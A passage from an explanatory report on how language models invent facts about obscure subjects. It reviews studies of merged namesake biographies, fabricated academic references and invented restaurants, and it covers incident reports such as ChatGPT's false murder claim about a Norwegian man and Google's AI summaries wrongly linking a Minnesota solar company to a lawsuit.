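Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied the second kind of error with 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by an average of 4.6 people or other subjects. They gave models five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama 2 13B combined two people named Dick Hanley, giving the birth year of a swimmer (1936) and the death year of an American football figure (1970).

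A biography that combines dates from two people's lives can get a perfect FActScore because Wikipedia supports both dates, even though the biography describes no real person. Chiang and Lee changed the method so that all the claims a reader would take to be about one person had to be true of the same person. In a human evaluation of 100 biographies per model, this lowered Llama's score from 94.8% to 78.4%. ChatGPT's score fell only from 98.3% to 92.1%, because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person. On an automated version of the test, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 13 billion.

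When a model wrote about only one of several people in the passages, it chose the one with the most page views in only about half of cases. Fame had little influence when the model had passages about all the candidates. Fame may matter more when a model answers from its weights. In that setting, the experiments on competing associations found that a more frequent association can displace a rarer one.

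There is some evidence that shared names also impair recall from weights. In Li's earlier test, models recognized 22.6% of researchers with common East Asian names or only an initial for a first name, compared with 44.6% of researchers with distinctive names. Li controlled for citation counts, but the two groups may differ in other ways, such as how much English-language text exists about them.

Citation counts have the same problem. Li examined researchers who seemed highly cited but little recognized, and found that most had been credited with the papers of namesakes in fields such as chemistry and medicine. They were less prominent than their records suggested, so the models' failure to recognize them was not surprising. Such errors weaken the measured link between citations and recognition.

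Li and Shi's prompts gave each person's role and field, which reduced confusion between people with the same name, and their judge gave no credit for a biography of a namesake. Someone who types only a name gives the model less information. A false biography can be hard to notice. On a measure of textual similarity to the reference answer, replies with no creditable fact averaged 0.80, compared with 0.88 for replies that earned credit. Some of the most misleading replies were entirely invented biographies of little-known researchers with common names, which described plausible work in the right field.

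## Invented academic references

Academic references are a convenient test of how invention depends on obscurity. Large databases list most published papers, so researchers can check whether a reference exists far more easily than they can check a claim about someone's career. Each real paper also has a citation count, which ranges from zero to tens of thousands and serves as a proxy for popularity. When a user asks for reading on a topic, the model picks the papers, so any invented paper comes from the model and not from the user's question. Studies usually report the fabrication rate as the share of a model's references that are invented.

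Databases are an imperfect check because they miss some real papers, and Google Scholar also lists works found only in other papers' reference lists. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found 16 conference papers that cited a real paper under a wrong title. Google Scholar listed 220 citations for the wrong title.

In the early study *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 mostly broad topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

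### One invented reference in pieces

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that scores customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 paper, but several parts of the reference match real work.

| Part of the reference | What GPT-4.1 gave | Closest real match |
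|---|---|---|
| First two authors | P. Chitturi and B. Raghunathan | Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan, who wrote a 2007 paper on product preferences |
| Other authors | R. Sciandra and J. Sikora | None identified |
| Start of the title | "RFM and CLV: Using" | A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee whose title starts with the same words |
| Rest of the title | "Customer Data for Improved Decision Making" | None identified |
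| Journal | *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice* | A real journal |
| Volume and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | None; the numbers are fictitious |

Niimi inferred these matches from resemblance alone, so they don't prove where the model got each piece. But the invented references look much like the spliced film records that Miao and Kearns's small models produced. Each piece is plausible next to its neighbors, and nothing in the reference shows that the combination is false.

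### Citation counts and accuracy

Niimi then asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up all 100 on Google Scholar. A fully correct reference scored 2, a real paper with some wrong details scored 1, and an invented paper scored 0. A follow-up, Niimi (2026), *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, reports that 15 references were fully correct, 68 had errors and 17 were invented.

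References above the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on average, compared with 0.725 for those below. For 81 references that matched real papers, Niimi also measured how similar GPT-4.1's text was to the true record. This similarity had a 0.75 correlation with the logarithm of the citation count. Above about 1,000 citations, the similarity was often close to its maximum of 1, and Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 recalls such papers nearly word for word.

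That conclusion is too strong. About half of the references had more than 818 citations, but only 15 of the 100 were fully correct. The similarity measure also penalizes errors lightly. One reference scored 0.798 despite invented co-authors and a wrong venue, volume and page numbers. GPT-4.1 gave a wrong co-author, year, venue and page range for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, even though that paper had more than 12,000 citations.

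The follow-up examined which details were wrong in the 68 references with errors. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right even for papers with fairly few citations. It almost never got the full list of co-authors or the journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and its volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi suggests that this is because titles and first authors appear in many kinds of text, while the other details seldom appear outside reference lists. This agrees with the evidence from trivia questions that exposure to a particular fact matters more than exposure to the name it belongs to.

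The accuracy of publication years, by contrast, had almost no correlation with citations (0.04). Niimi proposes that the model guesses a year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possible explanation is the prompt, which specified "recent" papers and used 2023 as the example year in its answer template. The follow-up compares four faulty references with the true records, and in all four GPT-4.1 gave 2023 for a paper from 2020, 2021 or 2022.

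### Inventions have no citation count

The correlation of 0.75 leaves out every invented paper, because a paper that does not exist has no citations. Among the real papers GPT-4.1 named, it described the highly cited ones more accurately, but the correlation does not show that it is less likely to invent a paper when the real ones on a topic are highly cited.

The comparison between papers above and below the median citation count has a different problem. Its statistics cover all 100 references, so Niimi must have placed the 17 invented ones in one group or the other. If they counted as having zero citations, all 17 were in the lower group, and their scores of 0 created most of the gap in average scores. The reported averages imply that the upper group had 49 references and the lower group had 51. Removing 17 zeros from the lower group would raise its average from 0.725 to about 1.09 and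 shrink the gap from 0.52 to 0.16. Even then, 12 of the 49 highly cited papers would be fully correct, compared with 3 of the 34 less cited ones.

GPT-4.1 also chose the papers itself. The real ones in the sample are those it could name correctly, so they are weak evidence of how it would handle a paper with five citations. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the obscurity of the topic or by asking about papers they have chosen in advance.

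### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders, from the widely known major depression to the less studied body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote a general review and a specialized one on digital treatments. The table shows how many references it invented.

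| | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The real references were also less accurate for the least familiar disorder. GPT-4o got every detail right in 64% of the real references on depression but only 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder.

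Linardon and colleagues used GPT-4o with the same wording, changed only the name of the disorder, and started a new session each time. Differences in phrasing therefore can't explain the results. But each cell of the table comes from a single review, so the study doesn't show how much the rate would vary if GPT-4o wrote the same review again. The significance tests also treat the references as independent, although errors in the same review may share a cause.

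The supply of real papers also differed. The prompt asked for at least 20 references, preferably from the past ten years. Researchers have run more than 100 trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Even a model that could recall every paper might not find 20 relevant ones for the review of digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder. A shortage of papers on a topic can therefore lead to inventions either because the model was trained on fewer of them or because too few exist to meet the request. GPT-4o gave only 17 references in that review, which may be why its rate of invented references was lower there than in the general review of the same disorder.

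A reference can be invented even if its link works. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, for 33 of its 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar or higher rates in neurocritical care, a small medical specialty. In that study, 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok were invented. Without the same test in a larger specialty, these rates can't show an effect of obscurity.

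### Two large audits

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and checked about 332,000 of them automatically. The share of invented references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 22% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 51% for GPT-5. The researchers also checked by hand 400 references that the automatic check had marked as invented, and they agreed with the result for 392.

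The prompt required exactly 10, 20 or 30 references and allowed no explanation or apology, so a model that followed it could not abstain or return a shorter list. The rates therefore reflect what models do when they have to fill a quota, and Xu and colleagues treat them as a baseline for comparing models rather than an estimate for ordinary use. A model could still do well by citing famous papers, and the real references that appeared most often were well known.

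Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten mostly small or mid-sized models on references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how closely its title, authors and year matched a database entry, and counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated. The reported hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, though these figures depend heavily on that cutoff.

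Most of the references scoring below 80 were probably real papers with errors in their details. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79, and when another model searched the web for 75 references in that range, it judged 71 to be real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Only 6% of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed publication.

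The two audits and Niimi's study would classify some references differently. In Niimi's study, GPT-4.1 cited a paper called "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with an author list close to that of a famous 2020 article. No paper has that title, but Niimi counted it as a flawed reference to the 2020 article, which had 19,612 citations. Xu and colleagues compared only titles and required them to be almost identical, so they would have counted the reference as invented. Rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same matching rule.

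The many near misses help explain why models invent so many references, because a model that has stored only part of a paper's record and fills in the rest would produce such errors. Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not predict that models would invent so many.

Knowledge alone does not explain the differences between models in Naser's audit. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar numbers of references that passed the strict test (3,149 and 2,949), but GPT-5-mini gave 406 that failed it, while Haiku gave 3,885. The instructions were to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers the models were confident existed. GPT-5-mini gave about half as many references in total as Haiku, so it may have followed the second instruction more closely.

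Some of Naser's prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from, which probably lowered the reported rates. When models had to recall papers themselves, more than half of their references failed the strict test. Naser also concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for them, because 3,030 replies to other prompts contained none. But those prompts told the models not to cite anything, so they don't show what models do when they are free to cite.

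Both audits found large differences between fields. In Naser's, 27% of references in artificial intelligence failed the strict test, compared with 50% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. Naser attributes the difference to how much of each literature was in the training text. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the rate ranged from 29% for research on language to 80% for digital libraries. Neither audit counted papers in any training text, and differences in the prompts may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues named an example paper in each prompt, and in artificial intelligence Grok 4 invented every reference, mostly by combining pieces of the examples.

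### Rare papers and new papers

Xu and colleagues found that 28% of references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Obscurity may explain part of this rise, because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. But a model cannot recall a paper published after its training text ends, however famous the paper is now. The year on an invented reference is also invented, so if models tend to give their inventions recent dates, the rate for recent years will be high even if they recall recent papers well.

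Naser's audit avoids the problem with dates because the prompt set the period. When Naser asked the models for advances from 2020 to 2025, 74% of references failed the strict test, compared with 55% for the most important and influential papers on the same topics. All ten models did worse on recent work. But the period includes papers from before and after the models' training cutoffs, and the second prompt favored famous papers as well as older ones.

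Recency also affects Niimi's results. The citation counts date from October 2025, but GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2024. A paper in a fast-growing area may have gained many of its citations after the cutoff, so its count would overstate how often it appeared in the training data. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning models efficiently, was among the topics on which GPT-4.1 did worst.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, separated rarity from recency by choosing 931 real papers in advance. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and authors and asked for the full reference. All three models could search the web.

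| Papers | Published | Median citations, by field | Details correct | References fully correct, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 2010–2022 | 500–3,567 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited | 2015–2025 | 0–7 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| New | 2025–2026 | 0–22 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The share of correct details was about 11 percentage points lower for rarely cited papers than for highly cited ones. It was another 17 points lower for new papers, although most of them had almost as many citations as the rarely cited group. Someone who compares only old and new papers could therefore mistake much of the effect of recency for an effect of obscurity.

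The models' training cutoffs do not fully explain the second drop. GPT-5 got 60% of details right for artificial intelligence papers from 2025 but only 35% for those from 2026, although both groups came after its October 2024 cutoff. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers. Search tool quality also seems to matter, since Gemini got 83% of details right for new papers while the other two models got 55–57%.

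All the papers in this test were real, so it measures false or missing details, not how often models invent papers. Most errors were omissions, which are less harmful than fabrications. Models left out 10.1% of all details and fabricated 1.8%. Because the models could search, the test also doesn't measure how much they would have recalled from their weights. Measuring that would require asking models without search about famous and obscure papers of the same age, all published well before the training cutoff.

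### Borrowed names

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers and preprints from 2020 to 2025. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and found that the share without a match was stable until late 2022, then rose. They attribute the increase to language models, which gives an estimate of about 147,000 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied.

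By August 2025, between 0.2% and 0.4% of references were invented in three of the collections, and 1.9% in the fourth, which covers social science, law and the humanities. These rates are far lower than those in the audits, presumably because authors find most references themselves and remove some of the false ones.

Names on invented references were 22% less likely than names on real ones to match any existing researcher, so many of them are probably invented too. The names that did match tended to belong to prominent researchers, who had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the researchers named on comparable real references from the same month and field. The reference on RFM analysis has a similar mix of names, with two surnames from a real marketing paper and two of unknown origin.

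Frequent exposure could explain the borrowing. If a name appears in many papers on a topic, a model will rate it as a likely author of another one. Part of the gap could have other causes. An author who checks a model's suggestions may be less suspicious of a reference with a famous name on it, so more of those references would remain in the finished paper. The name-matching method may also favor prolific researchers. Zhao and colleagues accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work, and someone with hundreds of papers is more likely to have written something close.

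The real references in the same papers were also skewed toward prominent authors, even compared with papers from the same subfield and month. Naser found a similar tendency when models listed papers directly. The real papers they named had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while typical papers in those fields have 50 to 100. A little-known researcher is therefore probably more likely to be left out of a model's reading list than to have an invented paper attributed to them.

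## Invented restaurants in thinly documented neighborhoods

Restaurants are harder to check than academic papers because they open, close and change names, and no single database covers them all. But researchers can use them to compare neighborhoods, because people write far more about restaurants in some neighborhoods than in others. If obscurity leads to invention, models should invent more restaurants where less is written about the real ones. Chen and colleagues tested this in five American cities.

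### Ten names for every request

The audit covered 304 neighborhoods: 88 in Houston, 77 in Chicago, 71 in New York, 42 in San Francisco and 26 in Boston. For each neighborhood, the researchers wrote 320 versions of the same request, each for an imaginary user. The users differed in age, sex, household income and whether they lived nearby or were visiting. Every request gave the neighborhood's name and coordinates and asked for ten restaurants within 5 km.

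Five models answered each version once, producing 486,400 lists. A second experiment, in which the models chose from a supplied list of restaurants, brought the total to nearly a million.

The prompt told the models to return only names, one per line, so a model that followed it could not abstain or explain that it knew only four restaurants in the area. The rates therefore don't show how often a chatbot invents restaurants when it is free to say that it doesn't know any. Differences between neighborhoods should mostly reflect what the models know, because the prompt pushes one term in the first section's formula close to 100% everywhere: the share of questions a model answers when it doesn't know the answer.

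### Matching names to real restaurants

Chen and colleagues compared the names with a database that they had built from two business listings obtained in 2024. The comparison had four steps:

1. They converted all names to lowercase, removed punctuation and replaced "&" with "and".
2. A text-embedding model turned each name into a series of numbers, so that similar names had similar numbers. A listed restaurant could be a match only if its similarity to the model's name was at least 0.9, where 1 means identical.
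3. The listed restaurant also had to be near the center of the neighborhood. Its distance score was e^(−d/5), where d is the distance in kilometers, and the score had to be at least 0.135. This allows distances of up to about 10 km.
4. If several restaurants passed both tests, the researchers chose the one with the best combined score, with 70% of the weight on the name and 30% on distance. If none passed, they counted the name as invented.

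The paper also describes the comparison set as restaurants within 5 km of the center. If the researchers applied that limit first, the distance test excluded nothing, and a real restaurant 6 km away would have counted as invented.

The invention rate is the share of *different* names that had no match. A restaurant that appears in 300 of a model's lists counts once, and so does an invented one that appears in a single list. Suppose a model's 320 lists for a neighborhood contain 100 different names, 31 of them invented, for an invention rate of 31%. If each invented name appears in five lists, inventions make up only 155 of the 3,200 entries, or about 5%. The share of inventions in a single list may therefore be far lower than the invention rate, or higher if the invented names recur more often than the real ones.

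The method checks only names, so it would miss false details about real restaurants, such as specials they never offered.

### Where the models invented more

On average, 31.1% of the names had no match. In New York, the rate was lowest in Manhattan and rose toward several neighborhoods in the outer boroughs. In Houston, it rose with distance from the center.

Chen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each neighborhood characteristic was related to the invention rate, holding the other characteristics, the city and the model constant. They call the coefficients standardized, but the standard errors are too small for a rate measured in standard deviations, so the table gives the coefficients as percentage points.

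| Characteristic of the neighborhood | Change in the invention rate when it is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Recorded visits to restaurants | −9.8 points |
| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 points |
| Median number of Yelp reviews per business | −2.9 points |
| Population density | −1.3 points |
| Share of workers who walk to work | +1.8 points |
| Median household income | +4.4 points |

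The results for visits and Yelp reviews fit the idea that models invent more where there is less text. But the visit figure is a total for all restaurants within 5 km, so it also reflects how many restaurants there are. An invented name is more likely to resemble a real one where the database lists more restaurants, and the regression did not control for the number of restaurants. The Yelp measure avoids this problem because it is a median per business, and its effect was less than a third as large as the effect for visits.

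Models invented restaurants more often in higher-income neighborhoods, contrary to what one might expect. Chen and colleagues suggest that affluent, walkable neighborhoods may have more small, private or niche restaurants, which residents know well but few people write about online. This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers' database might also lack such restaurants, in which case the audit would count them as invented even when a model named them correctly.

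The income result compares neighborhoods with the same share of graduates, so it doesn't mean that models invent more in rich neighborhoods overall. Richer neighborhoods usually have more graduates, and when a neighborhood is one standard deviation higher on both measures, the two effects nearly cancel, leaving the rate of invention about 0.9 points lower. In Boston and Chicago, invention rates broadly followed the cities' existing patterns of inequality.

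### Newer models and more varied lists

Newer models had lower invention rates. They also named a larger share of the real restaurants in the database at least once, as the last column of the table shows.

| Model | Names with no match | Listed restaurants named at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.2% | 2.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5% | 9.6% |

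The overall average implies a rate of about 41% for the fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B.

The newer models named a wider range of restaurants, so their lower rates didn't come from giving every user the same few famous ones. GPT-6 Luna named almost four times as many of the listed restaurants as GPT-4o-mini did. Its lists were so much more varied that, going by these averages, it also invented roughly twice as many different names, even though invented names made up a smaller share of the total.

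All these models are small or mid-sized, so the audit does not show how the strongest current models would perform. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, a page about an earlier Luna model, describes that model as designed for cost-sensitive work and roughly equivalent to the "nano" models in earlier GPT-5 families.

### Real restaurants that count as invented

The 31.1% includes any real restaurant that the database missed, such as one that opened after 2024. The researchers therefore added Yelp listings from April 2026 to the database and repeated the matching. The old and new rates correlated at 0.986 across combinations of neighborhood and model.

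This is good evidence that an outdated database did not create the geographic pattern, but it is little help in judging how high the rates really are. If the new listings had shown that half of the unmatched names in every neighborhood were real, all the rates would have halved, and the correlation between the old and new rates would still have been 1.

A study in Indonesia shows how much difference further checks can make. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) recorded 4,776 restaurants, cafés and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali, and asked four AI systems for recommendations there. Norly, which sells tools that help businesses become more visible in AI answers, funded the study, though Pitenin published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data.

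All four systems searched the web. The requests described what an imaginary visitor wanted, such as a quiet café to work in, and did not specify a number of names. The replies mentioned venues 12,439 times, and 19.7% of these mentions initially had no match. Pitenin then looked online for evidence of the unmatched names.

| Result of the check | Mentions | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|
| A listed venue under another name | 941 | 7.6% |
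| A venue that had closed permanently | 93 | 0.7% |
| A real venue outside the two areas | about 59 | 0.5% |
| Probably invented | 10 | 0.08% |
| Not resolved | about 1,340 | 10.8% |

Pitenin concludes that outdated recommendations are the real problem and that the systems almost never invented venues, but the second claim is too strong. Pitenin classed a name as invented only on strong evidence, and just one name, mentioned ten times, met that standard. Most of the unresolved names appeared only once, and they could be obscure real venues or inventions. The share of invented mentions could therefore be between 0.08% and about 11%.

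The American audit may also have counted some real venues as invented, because 38% of Pitenin's unmatched mentions were real venues under an old name, a nickname or a different spelling. If the same share of the audit's unmatched names were real, its invention rate would fall from 31.1% to about 19%. This is only an illustration, since the two studies used different matching rules and Pitenin counted every mention rather than each different name once.

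An audit that matches names against a database will count a closed restaurant as a correct recommendation if the database still lists it, and as an invention if the database has removed it, even though the model named a place that once existed. Pitenin found that 14 closed venues accounted for all 93 outdated recommendations. Reviews and articles about a restaurant stay online after it closes, so a well-documented restaurant may continue to appear in recommendations for years.

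### Searching the web and choosing from a list

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Luna access to web search to test whether it would invent restaurants less often. The invention rate fell significantly in only two of the five cities. The researchers tested only for a reduction, so the rate in the other three cities might have stayed the same or risen. Neighborhoods with high rates without search also tended to have high rates with it (correlation 0.88).

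The test may understate the benefit of searching. A search can find restaurants that opened after 2024, which the main database would not include, so some correct answers may have been counted as inventions. The model also had to give ten names even when it found fewer.

An earlier study in Singapore, *LAMP* (Balsebre, Huang and Cong, 2024), found that systems with search invented places much less often. A group of specialists in geographic data wrote 50 requests for nearby shops, restaurants and other places, then checked whether each model's suggestions existed. Without search, 12% of Llama 2 7B's suggestions existed, compared with 49% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 68% for ChatGPT 3.5. With search, the figures were 92% for GPT-4o and 94% for GPT-4. The systems with search also used stronger models, so search may explain only part of the difference.

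In the American audit, giving the models a list of real restaurants prevented inventions far better than search did. For each neighborhood, Chen and colleagues picked 100 restaurants at random from those within 5 km and told the models to choose ten. The invention rate fell to 0.0%. The new prompt also told the models not to invent restaurants, but the list probably explains the drop, because it reduced the task to copying names. A model that chooses from an outdated list will recommend closed restaurants.

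Some commercial products may already work similarly. According to *ChatGPT gains Yelp reviews, ratings for local answers*, a summary of news reports by the software vendor PinMeTo, ChatGPT can now show Yelp's business information in its replies.

Giving models a list to choose from does not help obscure restaurants much. Across all 320 imaginary users, the models never chose 41.5% of the restaurants on the lists. They were more likely to choose restaurants with more Yelp reviews, while a higher average rating made very little difference. Pitenin likewise found that the number of reviews predicted whether a venue appeared in an answer, but its rating did not. As with little-known researchers and reading lists, obscurity usually leads models to leave a restaurant out.

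As a third remedy, Balsebre and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations about 18,390 places in Singapore. The share of its suggestions that existed rose from 12% to 76%. In the training conversations, there was always a suitable place nearby. When there wasn't one, the fine-tuned model tended to invent a place close to the user.

The researchers then added conversations in which the nearest suitable place was far away. The share rose from 76% to 86%, and the model became more likely to suggest a real place farther away. With only 50 requests, the improvement amounts to five answers and could be due to chance. But it is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that a model trained always to give a certain kind of answer will do so even when it lacks the knowledge.

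### Other cities, small towns and villages

A benchmark of geographic knowledge gives less support to the idea that models do worst on poorly documented places. In *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used open map data to write 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each of several cities. One question asks whether Haidian Library, Silver Spoon Cafe or neither is a real place in Beijing. The library exists, and a language model made up the cafe for the test. Other questions cover relations between places, such as which roads meet, and details such as a road's length.

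The researchers tested 20 models on Beijing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 50% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for random guessing. Models rejected real places and relations more often than they accepted false ones, though Llama models were more inclined to accept false ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested some of the models on Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, and concluded that models hallucinate more about underrepresented places, but their results don't consistently show this. The table gives averages for the seven models with published results in all six cities.

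| City | Correct on whether places exist | Random guessing | Correct on all types of question | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 41% | 46% | 34% |
| Sucre | 48% | 39% | 42% | 35% |
| Kabul | 47% | 42% | 41% | 34% |
| Cairo | 45% | 44% | 40% | 37% |
| London | 42% | 43% | 40% | 37% |
| Beijing | 41% | 41% | 42% | 36% |

The models did best on New York, but they were better at judging whether places exist in all three underrepresented cities than in London or Beijing. The questions may not have been equally hard for every city. For example, a made-up café name might be easier to spot in Kabul than in London if the model that wrote it knew less about how people in Kabul name cafés. Recognizing a false name among three options is also a different task from recommending restaurants, where a model has to supply the names itself.

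Another version of the benchmark added the option "Cannot Determine". Models that often chose it fell in the ranking because abstaining earned no credit.

There is less evidence about small towns and villages. In *Richer Output for Richer Countries*, Bhagat, Vasisht and Pruthi (2024) asked five models for travel recommendations for a sample of places with more than 1,000 inhabitants from 190 countries. They recorded how often a model replied that it was unfamiliar with a place or that the place was not known for tourism, but they did not check whether the recommended sights existed.

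GPT-4 and Mixtral declined to recommend places more often in poorer countries, while the two Llama 3 models did not systematically decline. The models split the same way in the tests on little-known people. Recommendations were also less distinctive for poorer regions: by the researchers' measure, those for sub-Saharan Africa were 37–43% less distinctive than those for North America, depending on the model. A model with little information about a town can avoid inventing anything by giving generic recommendations, such as the local market or a walk by the river.

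Bhagat and colleagues also counted how often each country's name appeared in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Recommendations were more distinctive for countries with more mentions, but mentions barely correlated with how often GPT-4 or Mixtral responded that it was unfamiliar with a place. The number of times a country is named is a poor measure of how much the training text covers one of its villages, so this result does not rule out a link between those responses and how much information the models had about the place.

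## Incident reports about private people, small businesses and local events

Court documents, privacy complaints and news reports show what happens when someone acts on a model's false answer, while audits only count how often models invent restaurants or papers. Incident reports also cover subjects that researchers rarely test, such as a man with no public profile or a village festival.

In some of these incidents the system probably answered from its weights, and in others it summarized web pages. Sparse training data can directly explain an error when the system recalls facts from its weights. When a system searches the web, the error may instead come from a misleading page or from misreading an accurate one.

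### A false murder story

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or attracted public attention, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had become known after the deaths of two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in a pond near their home in Trondheim. It added that he was serving 21 years for murdering them and trying to murder his third son. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime.

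However, Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap in the story was close to the real one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* calls the origin of the answer unclear. The model may have seen his name next to Trondheim in its training text, or it may have guessed. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a likely setting for an invented Norwegian story, and about one in eight families with three children has three sons. This many matches would be surprising for any one person, but a great many people ask chatbots about themselves, and those who find true details in a horrifying story have more reason to complain.

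According to noyb, OpenAI released a version with web search only after Holmen last asked the question, so the answer probably came from the model's weights. Of the incidents discussed here, this one best fits the explanation that sparse training data causes invention. BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's statement that the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. When journalists asked the same question for Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, ChatGPT's answer mentioned business owners named Arve Holmen and stated that it was unclear whether they were the same person.

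noyb, a nonprofit in Vienna that brings privacy cases, filed the complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It argues that OpenAI broke the European Union's rule that companies must keep personal data accurate. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model until it gives accurate results about Holmen. But if the model has stored almost nothing about him, there may be no false record to delete, and a model that always answers could invent a different story next time. Training it to abstain when it doesn't recognize a name would deal with the cause more directly.

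Ireland's data protection regulator had taken the lead on the case by June 2025, according to noyb's case log. noyb still listed the complaint as pending about 20 months after filing it.

### A lawsuit against other companies

Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota and has about 200 employees, according to Today's General Counsel's *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law’s Application to AI Hallucinations* (2025). In late 2024, its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. The former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, Deccan Herald reports. The attorney general had never sued Wolf River.

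The false claim appeared in the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Wolf River Electric's court complaint, published with its *Summons* (2025), reproduces several versions. In one, Wolf River was "currently facing" a lawsuit. In another, the attorney general had sued it in 2022 along with other solar companies. A third included it among solar lenders, although it doesn't lend money.

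Google cited four web pages to support the first version. Two of them, an announcement by the attorney general and a local news article, are about a real lawsuit from April 2022. According to the complaint, they name the companies involved and never mention Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article about hidden fees in solar sales and a customer review, do not report a lawsuit against Wolf River. These descriptions come from the plaintiff, but anyone can check them against the original pages.

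The complaint does not deny that the newspaper article mentions Wolf River, so the system may have combined a page that mentions the company with pages about a lawsuit against others in the same industry and state. If so, it misread accurate pages, and sparse training data was at most an indirect cause.

The wording of the search may have contributed. The web addresses in the complaint show that people reached these summaries by searching for "wolf river electric lawsuit", which implies that a lawsuit exists. Google's autocomplete suggested that phrase to people who typed the company's name. Google says its suggestions reflect real searches, so customers looking into the false claim may have helped to keep the phrase appearing.

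People rarely publish pages saying that a company hasn't been sued, so a search for a nonexistent lawsuit will tend to return pages about other companies' lawsuits. This could happen with a famous company too, but the search would also return many more pages about the company itself.

Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. With the complaint, it sent a letter claiming losses of $24.7 million for 2024 (Reason, 2026). Google moved the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that Google had acted too late and sent the case back to state court, according to *Google’s Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026). The ruling did not decide whether the summaries were defamatory.

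In a similar case, a German court went further and ordered Google to stop spreading claims that linked two Munich publishing companies to fraudulent schemes. The claims had appeared in Google's summaries. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google left the text uncorrected after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter in 2026. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* notes that the order is a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment.

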